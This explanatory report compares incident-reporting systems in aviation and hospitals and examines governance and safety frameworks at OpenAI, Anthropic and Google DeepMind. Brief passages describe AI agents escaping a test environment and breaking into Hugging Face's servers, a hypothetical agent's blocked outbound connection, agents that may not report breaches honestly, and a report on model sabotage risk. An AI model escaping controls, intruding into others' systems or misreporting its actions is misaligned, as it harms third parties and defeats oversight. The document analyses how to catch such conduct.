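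The sheer number of reports made them hard to learn from. National reviewers could closely read only a small fraction of the two million, mainly those about deaths and severe harm. Carl Macrae, who studies safety in aviation and healthcare, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had copied aviation's practice of collecting reports but put too little effort into investigating them. England partly accepted the criticism and in 2017 set up a national body for investigating patient safety, modelled on the boards that investigate transport accidents.

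### What a rising count means

The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 incidents in a year and its staff report 10% of them, or 100. The next year, incidents fall to 800, but staff trust the system more and report 30%, or 240. A newspaper that judged safety by the number of reports could wrongly conclude that the hospital had become more than twice as dangerous.

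*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes growth from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000, and the system now receives more than 10,000 in a typical month. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer over that period, so the increase in reports does not mean that flying became more dangerous. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) found that English hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff ratings of safety culture, but found no link between reporting rates and death rates.

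A fall in the number of reports is just as ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter and business operators, received fewer reports over the first half of 2025. According to AIN (2025), the foundation's possible explanations included the season, better training and safer flying, but it cautioned that employees might have taken part less. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation called the year's decline encouraging and promised to check for "Reporting Fatigue".

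Separating the two explanations requires a second measurement that does not depend on people's willingness to report. Sari and colleagues used case notes, and airlines can use flight recorders, which register a steep descent whether or not the pilot mentions it. Without such a check, a regulator should not reward a company for a low count, since the easiest way to lower it is to discourage reports.

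### Does reporting prevent accidents?

Individual fixes, such as the new procedure at Las Vegas, are easy to document. NASA also credits its reports with contributing to the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. But it concedes that no one can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. The American system has covered the whole country since 1976, so researchers have no comparable group of airlines without it. Over the same decades, airlines also adopted better simulators, collision warning equipment and more reliable engines.

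The statistical evidence is indirect. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley modelled the number of accidents at American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They compared each airline with itself over time so that permanent differences between carriers would not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other carriers' accidents, and near misses whose danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear sign of danger.

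That result supports the principle behind reporting, but airlines seem to learn from a near miss only when people recognise it as one, and an expert analyst would be most useful for the less obvious ones. The study also measured learning from experience generally, so it doesn't show how much a confidential reporting system adds. And because airlines were not assigned near misses at random, some other change within an airline could have affected both its incidents and its later accidents.

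Hospital data offer no firmer proof. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed nearly six million incident reports from England in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* and found no significant association between a hospital's reporting rate and its mortality. Reporting could still be useful, since most incidents harm nobody and death rates depend heavily on how ill the patients were. But the case for it rests mainly on known examples of reports leading to fixes, and on the plausible idea that people can fix a hazard sooner if they hear about it. That is a reasonable basis for an inexpensive reporting system, but too weak to justify relaxing other safeguards because one exists.

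### The design choices

The systems differ in what they ask of the people who report and in what they offer them.

| Choice | ASRS | NTSB investigations | English hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Voluntary | Mandatory for accidents | Largely voluntary for staff; hospitals must report deaths and severe harm |
| Publicity | NASA removes names and publishes selected reports | The board publishes its findings | The NHS publishes totals for each hospital |
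| Protection | The FAA waives most penalties for honest mistakes | None from FAA penalties | Depends largely on the employer |
| Who analyses | Aviation experts at NASA | The board's investigators | Hospital staff, then national reviewers for the gravest cases |
| Feedback | Receipt, alerts and newsletter | Public report and recommendations | Varies by hospital |

Mandatory reporting works best for events that are hard to hide. An airline cannot conceal a crash, so the law can require a report and punish the airline for failing to file one. But only the crew may know about a brief altitude error, and a rule requiring them to report it would be nearly impossible to enforce, so the system has to offer them something in return for reporting. Similarly, an AI developer would be unlikely to hide an attack on another company's servers for long, but it could easily keep a blocked connection to itself.

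As Bond argued, protection lets some people escape a penalty they deserve. The 1979 compromise limits this by excluding deliberate violations and repeat offenders. Publishing reports allows customers and courts to hold an operator responsible, but people will write their accounts differently if they expect a lawyer to read them. Publication may not even inform the customers. *Mandatory Disclosure vs. Voluntary Review* (2026), a preprint, argues that people have no practical way to consult the NTSB's public accident records before booking a balloon ride or air tour.

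Feedback to people who report incidents is easy to neglect because a database can grow for years without it. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that voluntary reporting depends on people believing that a meaningful response will follow. Howell and colleagues found some support for this in hospitals, where reporting rates were higher if staff said that their employer kept reports confidential and told them what it had done about incidents.

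Many airlines now run their own reporting programmes, and the FAA offers limited immunity to pilots in these too. Company programmes can gather detail that a national system would not, but NASA warns that a company may suppress information that would embarrass it or help a competitor. Unless the company shares its reports, other airlines won't learn about the hazards in them, just as TWA was not told in 1974 about a hazard another airline had already identified.

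### Would it work for AI?

AI has no equivalent of the ASRS yet. The AI Incident Database, a public archive inspired partly by aviation's, held 815 incidents and 3,805 reports when Russo, Orlando and colleagues analysed it in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). Its reports come from journalism, academic papers and official inquiries, so it can record failures that became public but would rarely include a near miss that only a company's engineers had seen. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that governments set up a system for reporting harm that AI causes after release, and suggested that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks it uncovered. Some laws now require companies to report certain serious events, but these requirements are more like accident notification than the ASRS.

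Anonymity would be much weaker in AI than in aviation. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots alone sent NASA 4,695 reports, so a reader who learns that an unnamed pilot misread a chart has thousands of candidates. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. A report that describes an agent's tools, its test environment and how it escaped would let a competitor guess the company, and perhaps the team. An intermediary could remove those details, but other developers often need them to check their own systems. The intermediary could more realistically hide which employee filed the report, which would still help someone who is more afraid of her manager than of the public.

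Protection for people who report incidents is also harder to design in AI than in aviation. The ASRS waiver works because the FAA promises not to use its own power over a pilot's licence. AI engineers have no such licence. They risk losing their jobs or being sued for revealing trade secrets, and a regulator cannot remove those risks just by waiving its own fines. Their company may also face claims from customers and inquiries by several authorities, so anyone proposing a safe harbour (legal protection for those who report promptly and candidly) has to specify which claims it covers. Copying the ASRS exclusions, which include crimes, could leave the most instructive cases unprotected, because an AI agent that enters another firm's servers may have done something that prosecutors would treat as a crime if a person had done it.

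The biggest difference from aviation is who witnesses the event. A pilot usually knows that she made a mistake, can explain what she was thinking and has a reason to report it. An AI agent has no licence to protect, and a developer cannot assume that it will report a breach or explain its behaviour accurately. The reporter will usually be an engineer, tester or customer who notices something odd in a log. These people are more like a controller watching a radar screen than a pilot, and they will miss whatever they do not recognise as dangerous, as the invented company's engineer did with the blocked connection.

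AI developers have one advantage over hospitals, because they can record nearly everything an agent does with its tools. An outside reviewer could draw a random sample of those logs, look for attempts to cross a boundary and count how many anyone had reported, much as Sari and colleagues did with case notes. The reviewer would need access to confidential records and would miss actions that the logs did not capture, but could estimate the share of incidents that people report. That estimate could help a regulator judge whether a rise in reports came from more incidents or from a greater willingness to report them.

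## What can a board or trust do about safety at an AI lab?

A warning prevents harm only if it reaches someone who can act on it, such as the company's board of directors. The board can replace the chief executive, refuse to fund a project, demand internal documents or order the staff to delay a product. In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, so a director who keeps turning down profitable products may lose her seat. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to protect their directors from this pressure by letting a charity or a trust choose some or all of them.

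### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and by 2023 the charity's board controlled a business worth tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft and other investors had paid for much of the growth but could not vote for directors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

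OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman, and nobody could have forced it to reverse the decision. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. If the directors had held out, they might have been left with a company with almost no staff while the same researchers built the same models at Microsoft, where the board had no authority.

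The directors also gave employees no examples of what Altman had done, so the employees had little reason to take their side. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and people involved still disagree about what happened.

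The crisis is therefore poor evidence about how a board would handle a dangerous model, but it shows that a board can lose the company by dismissing a popular chief executive. A power to delay one release would be easier to use, since employees are less likely to resign over a delay of a few weeks.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's new board moved toward such a power in stages. In May 2024 it formed a Safety and Security Committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's own technical and policy experts, including the chief scientist and the head of safety systems (OpenAI, 2024). The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating the company's safeguards, so several members were reviewing their own work.

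That September the board removed this conflict. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were a retired general, a former general counsel of Sony, and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before each major release, and the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". This wording left unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

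The attorneys general of California and Delaware settled the question in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its investors. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they could have gone to court to stop the charity from giving up too much. They agreed not to object in return for several commitments:

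- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business, although it owns only about a quarter of the shares.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require new safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the model out.
- On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore the financial interests of stockholders.
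- Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the business, whose meetings he may attend as an observer.

In the hypothetical company described earlier, the testers doubted a score that fell just below the threshold. A committee that could only enforce the threshold would have had to allow the release. OpenAI's committee can halt a release even when the score is below the threshold, so it could have acted on the testers' doubts, provided someone told it about them.

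Apart from Kolter, the Foundation and the business at first had the same directors, including Altman, so most of the Foundation's directors were supervising decisions they were also responsible for at the business. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, served only on the Foundation's board. Even then, the committee needs directors who are willing to disagree with colleagues they also work with in another role.

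### Anthropic's trust and its shares

Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, influence over its board without creating a charity to own the company. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company expected some of its decisions to have consequences far beyond its own business and wanted directors who would weigh the public interest in them.

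The trust works through a special class of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, sets out five classes:

- Class T is a single share that belongs to the trust. It elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
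- Class A is the stock that the public can buy, with one vote per share.
- Class N belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google and carries almost no votes.
- Class E gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on a few specified matters.

According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the trust's share lets it elect four of the seven directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* identifies two of the other three as Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair.

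Anthropic's trustees have no direct say over a model. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release that Amodei supported, they would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, who could outvote the other three, or replace those directors if they refused. This might work in a dispute lasting months, but it is a slow way to stop a launch planned for the following week.

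The board itself can act faster. It has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, but under Delaware law a board committee has only the powers that the charter, bylaws or board give it. Nasdaq requires listed companies to have an audit committee but not a safety committee. OpenAI's committee has a firmer basis, because the company would risk a dispute with two attorneys general if it took away the committee's power to halt a release.

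### Who can overrule the trust?

The original terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust deliberately allowed a supermajority of stockholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this a failsafe that protects stockholders, and explains that the required supermajority grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful. A critical essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that the public knew very little about these terms. If the required majority was low enough, a few large investors might have been able to abolish the trust as soon as it opposed them.

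The listing in November 2026 left the trust's board majority in place and gave the founders more power. Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% by issuing more stock, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each founder has one vote on how to use the shared Class F share. If a majority cannot agree, its votes follow those of the public stockholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

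Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. This gives more weight to people who will not keep the money, and means the founders cannot remove the trust's powers on their own.

The arrangement takes account of what happened at OpenAI. Trustees who lost the support of the founders and most of the staff would struggle to run Anthropic whatever their formal powers, and a formal vote is more orderly than a threat of mass resignation. But the trust is most valuable when everyone inside the company wants to release a model and is wrong about the danger, and the founders and employees might then be confident enough to vote the trustees down.

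Mowshowitz also doubts that the trust is the right body to judge a dangerous model. He describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers support his view. In October 2026 the four were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. They are well qualified to choose directors, but they would need experts from outside the company to dispute a technical claim about a model.

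### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no comparable trust or charity, and their founders hold most of the votes. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. DeepMind therefore answers to Google's parent company, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half of the votes. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance, but it did so to settle a stockholder lawsuit over antitrust violations.

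A government can require independent oversight inside a company that one person controls. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, but the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 privacy settlement with the company required a committee of independent directors to oversee privacy. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority of the board can remove them. A regulator could impose the same conditions on an AI safety committee.

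xAI belongs to SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive, and The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in his hands. The directors of all three parent companies could order a delay. Their difficulty is that the person they would have to overrule can usually replace them.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it may stop | What it must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
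| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Any model release, even below the company's thresholds | Safety evaluations for major releases, and reports on models already in use |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Its existing directors | Nothing directly, but it can replace the directors of the business | Periodic safety briefings |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Nothing directly, but it can replace four of seven directors | Actions that could significantly alter the company |
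| Anthropic's board | The trust elects four directors, and the founders' share normally decides the other three | Any release or project, by majority vote | Whatever it requires executives to report |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | The board | Whatever the board allows it to stop | Whatever the board requires executives to report |
| Boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | Stockholders, with founders casting most of the votes | Any release or project, by majority vote | Whatever they require executives to report |

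### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

Directors largely choose what to ask for, but the law sets a minimum. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have held since 1996 that directors must make an honest effort to find out about serious problems. The rule comes from a case about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million to resolve claims that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2006. Directors break it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting the company's main risks, or if they deliberately ignore the system's warnings. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just poor judgement, and the judge in the Caremark case warned that this might be the hardest kind of claim to win in corporate law.

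For two decades plaintiffs nearly always lost. Then in 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people through listeria contamination. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers had received inspection reports. The court replied that the directors themselves needed a way to hear about food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule about what managers had to report.

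A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after a flight control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. No committee of Boeing's board was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. Managers reported to the board on safety when they chose to, and usually discussed it alongside production schedules and costs. Engineers' concerns about the aircraft did not reach the board. The judge found that after the first crash, the directors treated it largely as a public relations problem and did not investigate whether the aircraft was safe to fly.

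The judge had to assume at this stage that the stockholders' allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the directors were at fault. They settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

An AI lab would find it hard to argue that safety is a side issue. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its own prospectus. A board with no safety committee and no regular safety reports would look much like Boeing's. OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided that mistake, but the law sets few requirements for how well a reporting system works once it exists. The directors of the hypothetical company, for example, could not have deliberately ignored the blocked connection, because nobody had told them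 about it. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's partly fills this gap by holding that senior executives also have a duty of oversight and must report serious warnings upward.

The duty has other limits. Delaware's courts usually enforce it when a company has broken the law, but are much more reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk. In 2009 a judge dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors, who had failed to foresee the bank's losses on risky mortgages. Directors of an AI lab that released a dangerous but legal model could raise the same defence, though it weakens as governments pass safety laws for AI. Stockholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not to the people its product harmed. Delaware's rules also don't govern every developer. SpaceX, for example, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

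### What does a public benefit corporation change?

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors of an ordinary company can also turn down a profitable product, but they generally have to argue that doing so serves stockholders in the long run. Anthropic's directors can openly give danger to other people as their reason for delaying a model.

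Public benefit corporation status does little to force directors to put safety first. The law protects their decision about how to balance competing interests if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something a sensible person could approve. Directors who released a risky model could say that they had weighed the danger against its benefits to medicine, and they would probably win. Members of the public cannot sue over the balance, but stockholders can if together they own 2% of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. Anthropic's listing has therefore made such a suit much easier to bring, though many of the new stockholders may want faster releases.

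A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by 2024. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general is much stricter than the ordinary law because it removes stockholders' financial interests from safety decisions and gives public officials a reason to intervene if the directors disregard it.

### Would these bodies refuse a release?

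OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust improve on an ordinary board because their members can object without fear that investors will replace them, and because Anthropic's trustees gain nothing when the company's stock goes up. Both bodies can also influence decisions without using their power. An executive who knows that OpenAI's committee can halt a launch has a reason to fix a weakness before the briefing. Outsiders would not see this, so the lack of a public refusal does not prove that a committee is useless.

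Money could still influence the people the trustees and committee members rely on. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. But it also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice what it owes in that year. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Dario Amodei argued at the listing that the company's stronger finances would help it resist commercial pressure, and promised to take as long as necessary over safety. Anthropic can probably afford a delay of a few months. A longer one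 would be harder, because its rivals would keep releasing models and its employees own a great deal of stock.

Members' limited time is a more immediate constraint. Kolter was running a university department when OpenAI appointed him, and two of Anthropic's trustees run organisations of their own. Members with other jobs have to judge models that teams of full-time specialists have spent months building and testing. NASA's safety officials had much the same problem before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

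Nearly everything a board or trust knows about a model comes from the company's executives. OpenAI's committee has regular contact with the safety and security teams, so it may hear concerns that executives' summaries leave out. It would depend less on executives if it employed a few technical staff of its own, who could read the test logs and talk to testers without a manager present. The testers would also need a right to contact the committee directly and some assurance that doing so would not damage their careers. These changes would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

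Outsiders have almost no way to judge how the members use their powers, including whether they examine each model closely or approve whatever they receive. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee had reviewed the safety tests of its o1 model before launch. The company did not say what the members had asked, whether they had disagreed or whether it had changed anything as a result. Companies could answer those questions in a short public statement after each major release without exposing trade secrets.

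## How does a risk finding become a decision inside the company?

Executives settle most questions about a model before the board hears of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that describes how test results lead to a decision. At all three companies, specialists write the assessment and senior executives decide what to do about it. The frameworks differ more in how they handle a specialist's objection and in how much the public eventually learns.

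### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It sets two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented danger. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

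Before a release, a finding goes through these steps:

- Staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report, which includes any observation that should affect how people interpret the scores.
- The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as testing by outside experts.
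- If the model needs new safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each protection works and how much risk remains.
- The group recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards.
- The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

The testers in the hypothetical company would have had a better chance under this procedure. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so the group could order deeper study if a model scored 17 against a threshold of 20.

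The group depends on the executives it advises, who appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The executives can also decide without the group, because the framework does not allow it to "filibuster". The board can reverse their decision, and since October 2025 its Safety and Security Committee has been able to halt a release. However, the framework does not require anyone to tell the committee when the chief executive rejects the group's advice, so the directors would have to ask or rely on the executives to tell them.

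In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The newer document sets a lower threshold for serious harm. The Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and it adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of dangers.

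The Frontier Governance Framework also requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This resembles the expiring audit findings that Brundage and colleagues proposed. Staff follow an incident response plan to judge how severe an incident is and which teams to notify, but OpenAI's public summary of the plan does not identify who makes that judgement. Material changes to the framework go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. For decisions about individual models, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework.

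### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) organises decisions around Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Each report must estimate the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The company usually asks outside experts for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they must send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This should help prevent the problem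 in the hypothetical company, where the testers' doubt shrank with every summary.

The directors and trustees normally receive all this after the decision. They must approve a report only when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models pose relatively little risk, given the dangers that other companies' models already create. The extra approval is sensible because any company in a race can make this argument, and executives worried about falling behind are badly placed to judge it. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy's terms, so one of the two people who need the approval may also decide whether the argument played a major role and the approval is required.

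Anthropic also does not issue a Risk Report with each release. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For a sufficiently dangerous internal model, it has 30 days to do so. The policy doesn't require executives to send these analyses to the board, though executives must brief the trust regularly. A launch three weeks away, like the hypothetical company's, could easily fall between two reports.

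Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete version of the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, so their review will often arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier and may later require this.

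In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request an external review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This partly answers the concern that the trustees lack the technical knowledge to challenge the company about a model, because they can now get a second opinion without persuading the executives that they need one.

Anthropic's employees see more of the report than the public does. At least 200 of them receive the complete version, and others with ordinary clearance receive one with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all of these employees were entitled to the complete version. Anthropic said it restricted access because some information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

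### Google DeepMind's review councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, its version of capability thresholds, and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Google DeepMind (2025) said its assessments also identify other risks, analyse the model's abilities more broadly and end with an explicit judgement of whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

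Under the framework's February 2025 version, when a model triggered an early warning, staff would write a response plan for corporate bodies to review and approve. These bodies could include, for example, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google council for trust and safety compliance. In 2024, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

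These councils have more formal authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because they approve a plan instead of just recommending one. But senior executives run them, and the words "such as" let the company choose which council reviews a model. The 2025 text also included no procedure for handling disagreements between councils and no role for the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

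| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Staff, in Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Internal experts, in a Risk Report | Staff, in test results and a response plan |
| Who decides | The chief executive or his designee, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and trust approval in one case | One or more executive councils |
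| Who may overrule them | The board, or its Safety and Security Committee for a release | The board | Alphabet's executives and board |
| What the public sees | Test results and the reasons for major releases | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months, and analyses of much more capable models | Model cards and, for some models, a separate report on the framework's tests |

### Why did Anthropic drop its pause pledge?

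A company can also use its safety framework to bind executives in advance, by promising to stop if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic made such a promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which it called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as an unconditional promise to pause. The third version of the policy, announced in February 2026, no longer contained the promise to stop (Anthropic, 2026).

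The old promise had an exception, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out in their analysis for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The original policy of 2023 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version went further and let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. This exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct the public's stronger reading.

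Anthropic made the change mainly because of competition. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if Anthropic had continued. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the strictest security standards were not currently achievable.

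The company's second reason was that the old policy gave it an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because announcing that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Such conclusions could also require considerable judgement. On 10 February, according to Anthropic (2026), the company determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. A sceptic could say that Anthropic removed a limit it was about to reach. In its defence, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, although the policy did not yet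 require one.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict future safeguards, which it could relax if others did not match them. It now begins with looser ones and will tighten them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

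Williams and Freund mainly object that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. A pause would also have been a costly public warning, which might have pushed governments to act. Admitting to high risk in a Risk Report while carrying on will attract much less attention. They worry that other developers, many of whom modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without publishing reports like Anthropic's. They add that if competition is really the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone.

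Despite these objections, Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would find a reason not to keep. Their view of the pledge seems right, but competition explains only some of the changes to the policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic could have required the board to approve every model above a certain level of ability. Competition is a poor reason to omit that requirement, because a vote of seven directors takes little time.

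### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work within months of the rewrite. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI stopped some research work immediately and restarted it piece by piece under tighter controls.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a few days of tests on Astra, a model still in development, had shown large improvements in hacking ability. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it told the public the next day. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

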